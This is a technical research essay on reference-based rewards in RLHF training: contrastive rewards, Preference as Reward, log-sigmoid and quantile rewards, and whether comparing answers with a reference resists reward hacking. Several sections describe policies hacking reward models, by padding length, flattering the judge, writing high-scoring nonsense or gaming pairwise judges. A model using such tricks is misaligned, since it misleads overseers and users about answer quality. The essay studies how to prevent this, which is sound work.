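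The multiplier also brings back the arbitrary offsets that subtraction had removed. Adding five points to every score leaves the contrastive reward at 1 but raises $\lambda$ from 9 to 14. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so the denominator is close to zero. Taken literally, the formula gives a very large multiplier, or a negative one that rewards the worse answers.

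The experiment changed both the baseline and the size of the reward. It included no run with only the multiplier or only the subtraction, so the gain over plain PPO might come from either change.

### A theorem about noisy rewards

Shen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gain. They simplify the reward to 1 or 0 and let it make mistakes. A bad answer gets a 1 with probability $c_0$, and a good answer gets a 0 with probability $c_1$. Write $p$ for the chance that the policy's answer is truly good. Their theorem says that

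$$\mathbb{E}[r - r_{\text{ref}}] = (1 - c_0 - c_1)\,\Pr(r \neq r_{\text{ref}})\,(2p - 1).$$

They read the first factor as a penalty on uncertainty, because it shrinks as the reward gets less reliable. The second is supposed to encourage answers that differ from the reference, and the third is supposed to give less weight to hard prompts.

At the start of training, the policy is the starting model, so $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ have the same distribution and the left side of the formula is zero. But the right side is zero only if the reward carries no information ($c_0 + c_1 = 1$), if the two rewards always agree, or if exactly half the answers are good. With a perfect reward and a model that answers well 90% of the time, two of the model's answers get different rewards with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so the right side is $0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$ when it should be 0.

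The proof has two errors. First, it assumes that the two rewards are equally likely to agree whether the answer is good or bad. But if the references usually score 1, a good answer's reward will match theirs more often than a bad answer's will. With an informative reward, the two chances are equal only if a reference scores 1 exactly half the time. Second, the proof swaps $c_0$ and $c_1$ relative to its own definitions, which is harmless only if the two error rates are equal. The formula therefore holds for every policy only if references score 1 half the time and the error rates are equal.

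The correct formula is simpler. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the chance that the starting model's answer is good, and suppose the reward makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r - r_{\text{ref}}] = (1 - c_0 - c_1)(p - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is zero when the two models are equally good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, shows that the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$ is already in the noisy reward before subtraction. A good answer earns $1 - c_1$ on average and a bad one earns $c_0$, so the gap between them is $1 - c_0 - c_1$ with or without a baseline. The gap is 0.7 if $c_0 = 0.1$ and $c_1 = 0.2$, and 0.2 if both are 0.4. Subtraction removes only the constant $c_0$, which helps because $c_0$ may vary between prompts. This reduces noise, as baselines usually do, but adds no extra penalty on unreliable rewards.

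Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same factor for training with group-relative advantages in *Rate or Fate?*. In their analysis, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends as long as the factor is positive, while a negative factor makes the policy worse. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, they saw training switch from improving the model to making it worse at zero. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though the factor was still positive, at 0.4.

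The experiments also fit poorly with the theorem's third factor. If contrastive rewards gave less weight to hard prompts, gains on those prompts should be small, but Shen and colleagues report the largest gains on prompts where the starting model scored poorly. Part of that may be regression to the mean, because a prompt whose few sampled answers happened to score badly will tend to score better when new answers are sampled.

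### The ChatGLM ablation

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University ran the cleaner experiment while training the models behind ChatGLM, a public chatbot. Their reward model's scores differed greatly between tasks such as creative writing, mathematics and role-play, so a high score didn't reliably mean a good answer. They generated one reference answer per prompt in advance and subtracted its score. They did not otherwise normalise rewards or advantages.

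Hou and colleagues then trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without the subtraction, under the same settings. The reward improved similarly in both runs. With the subtraction, it started near zero, which they say made training more stable. They also point to the loss curve as evidence. They list the subtraction among their main practical lessons.

Their other measurement, the KL divergence from the starting model, points the opposite way. According to the text, it grew much *less* in the run without the reference. If so, subtraction gave about the same gain in reward with more drift. But they describe the smaller drift as "as expected", which would make more sense for the run with the reference, so they may have mixed up the two runs.

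Hou and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the two models' answers. People preferred the PPO model on 30% of prompts and the starting model on 15%, but that is evidence for PPO and the reference combined, and doesn't show how well PPO would have done without the reference.

### What could produce a gain?

Subtracting a reference's score can help because real critics start out wrong and learn slowly. An ideal critic would make the subtraction unnecessary. Suppose a policy's answers average 9 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the critic predicts 5.5 for both. A typical answer to the first prompt then gets an advantage of $+3.5$ and a typical answer to the second gets $-3.5$, even though neither is better or worse than usual for its prompt. If the references score 8 and 1, subtracting those scores brings both averages to 1, which even a critic that can't tell the prompts apart can learn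 to predict.

Developers usually initialise the critic from the reward model, as Shen and colleagues do, so its first predictions are on the scale of the raw scores. Subtracting the reference's score makes those predictions less accurate. A critic that initially predicts zero would benefit from the subtraction immediately. The critic also isn't given the reference, so an unusually good or bad reference adds an error that the critic can only learn by memorising the prompt.

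Other errors in the critic depend on the position in the text, and subtracting one number from the final score can't correct them. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes one such error in models that write long chains of reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. A critic copied from it therefore gives the early part of a response too low a value. This makes the early tokens look better than they are, and the policy drifts towards short outputs. The paper's remedy, which *VAPO* (2025) also adopts, is to train the critic on a fixed policy until its predictions settle, before PPO begins.

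Subtracting the reference's score also only partly corrects for differences in scale between prompts. If scores range over ten points for stories and one point for mathematics, subtraction lines up the middles of the two ranges but leaves one ten times as wide as the other.

Subtracting a reference's score can also preserve differences between answers that clipping would erase. Many PPO implementations cap extreme rewards. With a cap of 5, answers that score 9 and 8 both get a reward of 5. Subtracting a reference's score of 8 first gives them rewards of 1 and 0, both below the cap. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends clipping rewards to keep PPO stable. It also reports that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference to training, whereas Shen and colleagues found it harmful, so developers can't assume that such details have the same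 effect in every setup.

Finally, a baseline can change the path training takes, which matters because training stops long before the theoretical optimum. In the earlier example with scores of 9 and 8 and no baseline, whichever answer the policy samples becomes more likely, so a policy that happens to sample the worse one repeatedly can get stuck on it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour. It finds that baselines can lead to different outcomes even when they give the gradient the same variance. A low baseline makes the policy settle on an action early, while a high one makes it less likely to repeat the action it just took. For one algorithm, natural policy gradient, even the baseline with the least variance can lead to a worse policy, while some larger baselines guarantee the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes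 much of the benefit of baselines to less aggressive updates. Both papers study small problems with few actions, so it's an open question how much this matters for a language model with a critic and a KL penalty.

The published experiments give little evidence for choosing between these explanations. Shen and colleagues varied the number of references but not the critic or the clipping, and the multiplier they used is another possible explanation. Hou and colleagues tested the subtraction on its own, but recorded only reward, loss and drift.

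### Later uses of the starting model's scores

There seems to be no independent repeat of the contrastive-rewards comparison, but the idea has since been used to train models for reasoning without a critic. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduces A\*-PO, which also samples from the starting model in advance. It uses those samples to estimate the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach on each prompt. It then subtracts that estimate from the reward during training, so it needs only one new response per prompt. In A\*-PO, the estimate has to be accurate because the method fits the policy to the difference by regression, and a wrong estimate gives it the wrong target.

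Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, deal with a weakness of contrastive rewards, which is that the stored scores go out of date as the policy improves. They reweight the starting model's scores to predict how a better policy would do:

$$V_\beta(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[r(x,y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

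If the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time, a very large $\beta$ gives a baseline of 0.2, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives 0.65. At each step the algorithm picks the $\beta$ that best fits the latest rewards, and this value generally falls as training goes on. BASIS then refines each estimate with the rewards of other prompts in the batch.

In a test on mathematics problems, this method's baseline had 69% less error than that of REINFORCE++, which uses the average reward of the whole batch. With one new response per prompt, it was also more accurate than averages over groups of eight responses, although that count leaves out the answers sampled in advance. Without the refinement, the reweighted starting-model scores were considerably less accurate. These results suggest that a reference fixed before training gives a useful first estimate of the right baseline, and that adding the policy's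 current results can improve it.

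## What changes when the reward is the chance of beating the reference?

When the reward is the answer's score minus the reference's, it has no ceiling, so an answer that scores 40 points above the reference earns a reward of 40. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap $g = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ into the estimated chance of beating the reference, $\sigma(g)$, which can't exceed 1. If that chance is the reward, how much an extra point of score adds to the reward depends on the slope of the curve, $\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))$.

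| Gap | Chance of winning | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 |

An answer that moves from a gap of 4 to a gap of 6 earns about 0.016 more, whereas the raw score would give it 2 more. Researchers call this flattening of the reward curve saturation. The curve also flattens below the reference, where its slope at a gap of −4 is 0.018, the same as at 4.

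### A flaw still wins, but by less

The sigmoid is always increasing, so for a fixed reference the highest-scoring answer still gets the highest reward. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove more generally, in *Preference learning made easy*, that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every reward that increases with the win probability has the same best policy. So if the reward model mistakenly gives nonsense the top score, the best policy under any of these rewards is to write nonsense.

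The nonsense answer's lead is much smaller, though. In the earlier example, the nonsense scored 50, an honest answer 9 and the reference 8, so the nonsense led the honest answer by 41 points. As win probabilities, the two earn 1.00 and 0.73, a lead of 0.27. If the other answers in a batch differ by about a point, a 41-point outlier dominates the update. After the sigmoid, those answers differ by about 0.2, so a lead of 0.27 no longer stands out.

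With a KL penalty, the smaller lead can change which policy training produces. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.27 makes nonsense about 15 times more common relative to the honest answer. If the starting model wrote nonsense once for every million honest answers, the trained policy would write it about 15 times. With the raw score, the factor is $e^{410}$, so the trained policy would write almost only nonsense.

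But Fu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005 in their main experiments with PAR. At that value the factor is about $10^{23}$, so the best policy in this example still writes nonsense when the reward is the win probability. Any protection at that setting therefore has to come from the path training takes toward that policy.

The sigmoid also limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. If the starting model supplies the references, its average chance of beating them is 0.5. That chance can't exceed 1, so training can raise the reward by at most 0.5. The best policy's KL penalty can't be larger than this gain, so its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $0.5/\beta$, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.005$. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this form for any bounded reward in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*.

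Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where a ceiling on the reward would matter a lot. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. A ceiling makes arbitrarily high reward impossible. However, the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the danger is hypothetical for models like those.

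The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) places the raw score and the win probability in one family of objectives. Each objective maximises the average of a non-decreasing function of the win probability, minus a KL penalty. Using the probability itself gives the reward discussed here, and using its log-odds gives the ordinary objective. The log-odds have no upper limit, rising from 4.6 at a win probability of 0.99 to 9.2 at 0.9999. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which is a different method from PAR despite its name, repeats the resulting criticism that DPO, which relies on the log-odds, overfits preferences and ignores the KL penalty when those preferences are nearly certain.

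### Which improvements count

The best policy depends only on the reward divided by $\beta$, so shrinking the rewards on one prompt has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty there. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use this to study models that get several tries at a problem. They show that training for at least one success in $k$ tries is the same as ordinary training with each reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the final policy's success rate on that problem. With four tries, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem the final policy solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time, which shifts training effort to the hard problems.

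The sigmoid also reweights prompts according to the gap. At a gap of 4, a small improvement in score adds about 1/57 as much reward as it would under the raw score, which is equivalent to making the KL coefficient 57 times as large. The policy therefore gains little from improving answers that already win easily. Unlike the multiplier for repeated tries, the sigmoid also gives less weight to prompts where the policy is far behind. This matters less when the starting model writes the references, because the gaps then start near zero.

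Win probability also favours reliable answers once the policy is ahead. Suppose one policy always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores 5 points above it half the time and ties with it otherwise. The second has the higher average lead, 2.5 points against 2, but its chance of winning is only 75%, compared with 88% for the first. When the policy is behind, win probability favours less reliable answers instead. A policy that always trails by 2 points has a 12% chance of winning, while one that ties half the time and trails by 5 otherwise has a 25% chance, despite its lower average score. These preferences matter only because real policies can't write the top-scoring answer every time.

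### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues designed PAR so that the reward is bounded and rises quickly at first before leveling off. They wanted a bound because a critic has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. The reward rises quickly at first because the policy begins as a copy of the model that wrote the references, so the first gaps are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. They also compared the reward model's win probabilities with the verdicts of a separate judge. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4 points. Above that, a higher probability was a poor guide to quality.

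They also give a theorem that limits the variance of the return, which at any point in a response is the sum of the rewards still to come, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per token. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1,000,000 for the $\gamma = 0.999$ used in the experiments. A simpler argument gives a much lower limit. PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, and a number in that range has a variance of at most 0.25. Both limits hold for any reward in the same range, with or without a reference.

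The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting model generated ten references per prompt. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday requests. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. The table also gives MT-Bench scores.

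| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained with the raw score as its reward had collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one such model wrote a series of ornate technical phrases with almost no meaning.

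A win rate of 0.1% is a weak baseline, probably in part because of the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues list one coefficient for these runs, 0.005, but the same coefficient restrains training on raw scores much less than training on win probabilities. Near the reference, PAR at 0.005 behaves like raw-score training at 0.02, and at a score gap of 4 it behaves like raw-score training at 0.28. In a separate test by the same group, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of raw-score training. PAR prevents the collapse shown in the table, but a stronger penalty might also have reduced it.

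### The bound or the reference?

Min-max scaling, which uses no reference, subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, so every reward falls between 0 and 1. It came within 4 points of PAR. The results are for single checkpoints on 805 questions, where the standard error of a win rate near 70% is about 1.6 points. Most of the improvement over the raw score therefore doesn't depend on comparing answers with a reference. If scores ranged over 20 points, min-max scaling would act like a KL coefficient of 0.1 on raw scores, the value that helped in the separate test. Putting a fixed ceiling on the raw score, also without a reference, reduced reward hacking too.

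Bounding the reward isn't enough by itself, though. Clipping limits the reward at any given moment, but the limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. The run with clipping did as badly as the run with the raw score, and its answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference. It rewarded early progress very little, then rose abruptly, and the policy went on to hack the reward.

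The gap between PAR and min-max scaling widened in a second pass through the data, as min-max scaling's win rate fell while PAR's held steady. The shape of the reward could explain this even if the reference had no effect, because min-max scaling rewards each extra point equally across the whole range, whereas the sigmoid levels off.

The best evidence that the reference helps comes from comparing $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ with $\sigma(r)$. The version without a reference did substantially worse, even when PAR used only a single reference. But $\sigma(r)$ centres the curve on a score of zero, which has no particular meaning, so the reference may have helped only by moving the curve to a sensible place. Centring the sigmoid on the average score of the starting model's answers across all prompts would have shown whether a single constant works as well as adjusting for each prompt, but the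 paper reports no such run.

Theory gives some support to a centre that varies by prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues show that, among rewards between 0 and $B$, a step function leads a KL-penalised policy to the highest average score. It gives the full $B$ to any answer that scores above a threshold and nothing to any answer below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average score that the resulting policy achieves. They then soften the step into a sigmoid, which gives a reward much like PAR's. The proof assumes the scores are correct and uses $B$ only to limit movement away from the starting model, so it doesn't show that a threshold resists hacking.

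The experiments steered a model as it wrote, without training it. For two steering methods, the average scores were 3.26 and 3.10 with the raw reward, 3.29 and 2.96 with a plain cap, and 3.40 and 3.37 with the softened threshold. Moving the threshold to the average score of the starting model's samples gave 3.30 and 3.18. In these tests, where the curve was placed mattered more than whether it had a ceiling.

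### Results with other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the PPO comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four models. Training on the raw score collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but training with PAR didn't. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither collapsed and PAR had no clear advantage. They acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer, so developers have more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

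Final win rates differed less between the two rewards under GRPO than under A2C, an algorithm that uses a critic. Under GRPO, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher with the raw score, at 84%, than with PAR, at 81%. Under A2C, Gemma2-2B ended at 40% with the raw score and 74% with PAR.

Besides the lack of a critic, GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably makes the effect smaller, because it undoes much of the saturation. With two answers in a group, the better one gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, whether the rewards are gaps of 4 and 6 or their sigmoids, 0.982 and 0.998. In a larger group the sigmoid still has some effect. If five answers have gaps of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, the best answer's advantage exceeds the second best's by 0.93 without the sigmoid and by 0.08 with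 it. But once all five gaps are between 4 and 6, the division scales the small differences in reward back up to full size. Saturation then does little to restrain a policy that is already far ahead of the reference, which is where the reward model is least reliable.

Zhang and Ranganath found weaker evidence for rewarding the win probability. They trained Pythia-2.8b, an older open model, with PPO, using the win probability, its logarithm or its log-odds as the reward. They tried four KL coefficients for each and measured win rates against the starting model with a separately trained judge. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, where the log-odds amount to the ordinary score, the best win rates on Anthropic's conversations were 70.5% for the log-odds and 69.9% for the win probability. On OpenAssistant's conversations, they were 66.7% for the log-odds and 62.0% for the win probability. No reward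 was consistently best across the settings, and optimisation success predicted the win rate better than the choice of reward did.

The results are noisy, with standard errors of up to about 4 points, and picking the best of four coefficients inflates every method's score. Even so, they suggest that a developer can get much of the sigmoid's benefit by tuning the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't tune the penalty separately for each reward.

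### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, arrived at a similar reward by asking what training should aim for. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The ideal policy is then the starting model restricted to good answers, which by Bayes' rule means multiplying the probability of each answer by its chance of being good. A KL-penalised policy multiplies probabilities by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the two match if the reward is the logarithm of the win probability:

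$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Other values of $\beta$ make the preference for good answers stronger or weaker.

They illustrate the effect with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by ten, although few readers would notice a difference between them. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

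The log-sigmoid levels off above the reference almost exactly as the sigmoid does, but it is steeper below the reference. At a gap of −4, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.98 and the sigmoid 0.018, so improving the worst answers still raises the log-sigmoid reward substantially. The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, which violates the first of PAR's two principles.

Lambert points out, in discussing how reward models learn, that maximising an average probability is not the same as maximising an average log-probability. The difference also matters when the reward is the chance of beating the reference. Suppose one policy wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, while another wins 45% of the time on all of them. The first has the higher average win probability (50% against 45%), but the second has the higher average log-probability of winning (−0.80 against −1.20), because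 the logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero.

The logarithm also makes it easy to combine goals. Adding the log-probabilities that an answer is helpful and that it is harmless gives the log-probability that it is both, provided the two judgements are independent for a given answer. For example, an answer that beats its references 90% of the time on each quality has the same total raw score as one that beats them 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The balanced answer gets the higher total after the transformation, because it has an 81% chance of beating its references on both qualities, compared with 45% for the other answer.

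Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful, harmless or both. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. They varied the KL coefficient and compared models that had moved equally far from the starting model, which is fairer than giving every reward the same coefficient. The transformed reward gave better results at every distance, according to both of their automatic judges. The raw reward had encouraged models to format answers as lists and tell users to consult a professional, and the transformed reward reduced both habits.

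Subtracting the reference's score without applying the log-sigmoid did not change the results, as expected from the argument about baselines. Applying the log-sigmoid without the reference made them worse. This second test, like the comparison with $\sigma(r)$, centred the curve on zero rather than on a well-chosen constant.

The log-sigmoid's weak performance in the PAR experiments is consistent with these results. With a reference at the 85th percentile, most early answers fall on the steep part of the curve, where the log-sigmoid behaves almost like the raw score and needs a similar KL penalty. The KL coefficient of 0.005 provided little restraint.

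### Rewarding an answer's rank

The sigmoid depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If every score were ten times as large, a gap of 1 would become a gap of 10, and the win probability would jump from 73% to almost 100%. A quantile reward avoids this by using only the order of the scores. It is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the new one, so an answer that beats or equals 80 out of 100 of them gets a reward of 0.8. This is also the new answer's win rate against a random answer from the starting model when the judge always picks the higher score. The quantile reward removes differences between prompts in both the level and the spread of the scores, while subtraction removes only differences in level.

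Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the quantile for another reason. The best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With ordinary rewards, $Z$ is an average over every possible answer and is very hard to estimate. But if scores rarely tie, the quantiles of the starting model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. Then $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ exactly. The algorithm, QRPO, can therefore calculate how likely each answer should become and fit the policy to that target, one answer at a time.

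At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. The best possible answer becomes ten times as likely, and a median one becomes fifteen times less likely. No answer can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely, which protects against rare flaws much better than the sigmoid does. If the starting model writes a piece of high-scoring nonsense once in a million answers, the best policy at $\beta = 0.005$ writes it about once in 5,000. With the sigmoid at the same $\beta$, the policy in the earlier example wrote almost nothing but nonsense. The quantile doesn't depend on how far the nonsense outscores other answers, so replacing answers that already rank near the top gains little.

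Best-of-$N$ sampling has a similar limit. It draws $N$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre describe their best policy as an approximation to best-of-$N$ with $N = 1/\beta + 1$, or 11 at $\beta = 0.1$. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the odds that best-of-$N$ beats the starting model are $N$ to 1 when there are no ties, so best-of-11 wins about 92% of the time.

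Estimating a quantile takes extra samples, but sometimes only a few. QRPO did well with one reference per prompt when the training answers came from a stronger model, and with three in another setting. With one reference, the reward is 1 if the answer matches or beats it and 0 otherwise. When the training answers came from the starting model itself, more references kept improving the results.

Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO reached length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 50.6% and 49.8% with two datasets, while the best competing method scored 49.2% and 47.0%. On programming problems from LeetCode, it passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, it was roughly level with the best alternative. These tests compared whole algorithms, so they show that quantile rewards work well, but not that quantile rewards beat raw scores or win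 probabilities under the same algorithm. QRPO's answers were less biased towards length than DPO's, but REBEL, which trains on raw score differences, showed the same improvement, so the reward model probably caused it.

### Training and testing against the same opponent

In the main PAR experiment, the starting model wrote the training references and was also the opponent in the win-rate tests. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the tests, so a policy couldn't do well just by exploiting the reward model. But the tests still measured almost exactly what PAR trains for, while the raw-score policy was trained for a different goal. In the example above, the policy that always beat the reference by 2 points had a higher win rate than the erratic one but a lower average score, so it would do better on a win-rate test but might not on a test of average quality.

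*Faster WIND* (2024) treats this match between training and testing as an advantage, since common benchmarks report win rates. That is reasonable if users care about how often the new model beats that opponent. But the policy could learn to exploit that opponent's habits. For example, if the starting model's answers are usually too short, a policy could win nearly every comparison by adding detail, but gain much less against an opponent that already gives enough.

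How people use the model can also change which reward is best. *InfAlign* (2024) trained on quantile rewards and found that using the quantile itself or its logarithm worked best for an ordinary win rate, but neither was best when the model wrote four answers and a selector kept the top one.

MT-Bench is a partial check on PAR, because its judge grades each answer without comparing it with the starting model's. PAR came first there too, with 5.06 to min-max scaling's 4.88, and the raw score was again far behind. The choice of opponent therefore doesn't explain why PAR avoided collapse. The evidence for PAR over min-max scaling is weaker. It consists of a 0.18-point lead on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, and a win rate against the model that wrote PAR's references.

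## Does comparing with a reference make reward hacking harder?

The argument in favour starts from the judge's mistakes. Write an answer's score as its true quality $q$ plus the judge's error $e$. The difference between the new answer's score and the reference's is then

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \big[q(x,y) - q(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \big[e(x,y) - e(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Any error common to both answers cancels, just as a reward model's arbitrary offset for a prompt does.

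A policy can't exploit an error that affects every answer equally. Reward hacking needs an error that depends on what the policy writes, and if only the new answer uses a trick, comparing it with a reference removes none of the points the trick gained. Suppose the judge adds 3 points for flattery. An honest answer with a true quality of 6 scores 6, while a flattering answer with a true quality of 5 scores 8. The table gives each answer's lead over two possible references, with its chance of winning in brackets.

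| New answer | Score | Against a plain reference that scores 6 | Against a flattering reference that scores 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 0 (50%) | −3 (5%) |
| Flattering | 8 | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |

The flattering answer scores 2 points higher than the honest one in both columns. When the reference flatters, the 3-point bonus cancels for the flattering answer, but the honest answer loses 3 points because it doesn't flatter. Using the win probability as the reward shrinks the flattering answer's lead but doesn't reverse it.

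This arithmetic may not hold for a judge that reads the two answers together, because its bonus for flattery could differ from 3. The flattery might count for less next to a plain answer with the same content. If the bonus fell to 0.5, the flattering answer would beat the plain reference only 38% of the time, and training would discourage flattery. But the contrast could instead make the flattery stand out and raise the bonus. If the bonus rose to 5, the flattering answer would win 98% of the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether reading a second answer makes a judge's errors larger or smaller.

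### Tests in training

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test that favours using a reference. They were building a chatbot for emotional conversation at the company NatureSelect, and fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a large reward model that scores one answer at a time, on their own preference data. One training run used the model's raw score as the reward. Another used the model's estimated probability that the new answer would beat a fixed reference answer, taken from the preferred answers in the same data.

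With the raw score, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, when the reward rose sharply and the answers became much longer. With the reference, the same thing happened after about 4,000. The reward model had learned to favour length because the preferred answers in the preference data were usually the longer ones.

WorldPM scores answers separately, so this run compared them by subtracting their scores and applying a sigmoid, and subtraction can't remove a bonus for length. The sigmoid may explain why hacking started later, since the run with the reference also replaced an unbounded score with a probability. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same reference but turned the probability into a win-or-lose reward, hacking started later still, so the shape of the reward made a difference by itself. The evidence for Preference as Reward is uncertain for a similar reason, since its test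 without a reference also moved the centre of the sigmoid.

The same group also trained against a second judge, a language model that reads both answers and reasons before picking one. Reward rose steadily, and length didn't explode. The argument about side-by-side reading applies to this judge, but it differed from WorldPM in too many other ways to credit the comparison. It reasoned in words, gave win-or-lose rewards, and ran alongside another reward for sounding human. High accuracy on a fixed test set evidently doesn't make a judge hard to hack, since WorldPM scored 98.0% on one and this judge scored 93.3%, although this judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders.

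Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence against comparison in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge, to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure how often the judge was wrong.

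In their standard setup, the judge read one solution and voted several times on whether it was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions from the policy and picked the better one, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped that a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a correct one. Instead, the policy hacked the pairwise judge faster, even though both versions used the same total number of judgments. Pairwise rewards trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness.

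This may be partly because the judge must name a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. A judge that reads one solution at a time can reject two wrong ones. The policy began with an accuracy of roughly 65%, and at that rate two independent solutions are both right or both wrong at least 54% of the time. More than half of the early rewards therefore went to solutions whose final answers were no more correct than those of the solutions they beat.

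Kenton and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary, and it had no held-out problems. It also compared two fresh samples from the same policy, which are likely to share whatever reward hacks the policy has learned so far. The result doesn't directly apply to comparison with a fixed reference known to be correct, because a sound judge could then mark every wrong solution as a loss.

Their main experiment shows that a judge can benefit from a different kind of second text, a short critique of the solution. A copy of the policy wrote the critiques and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With this critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% and then held up, while the run without it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The critique's length had to be limited because, in early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

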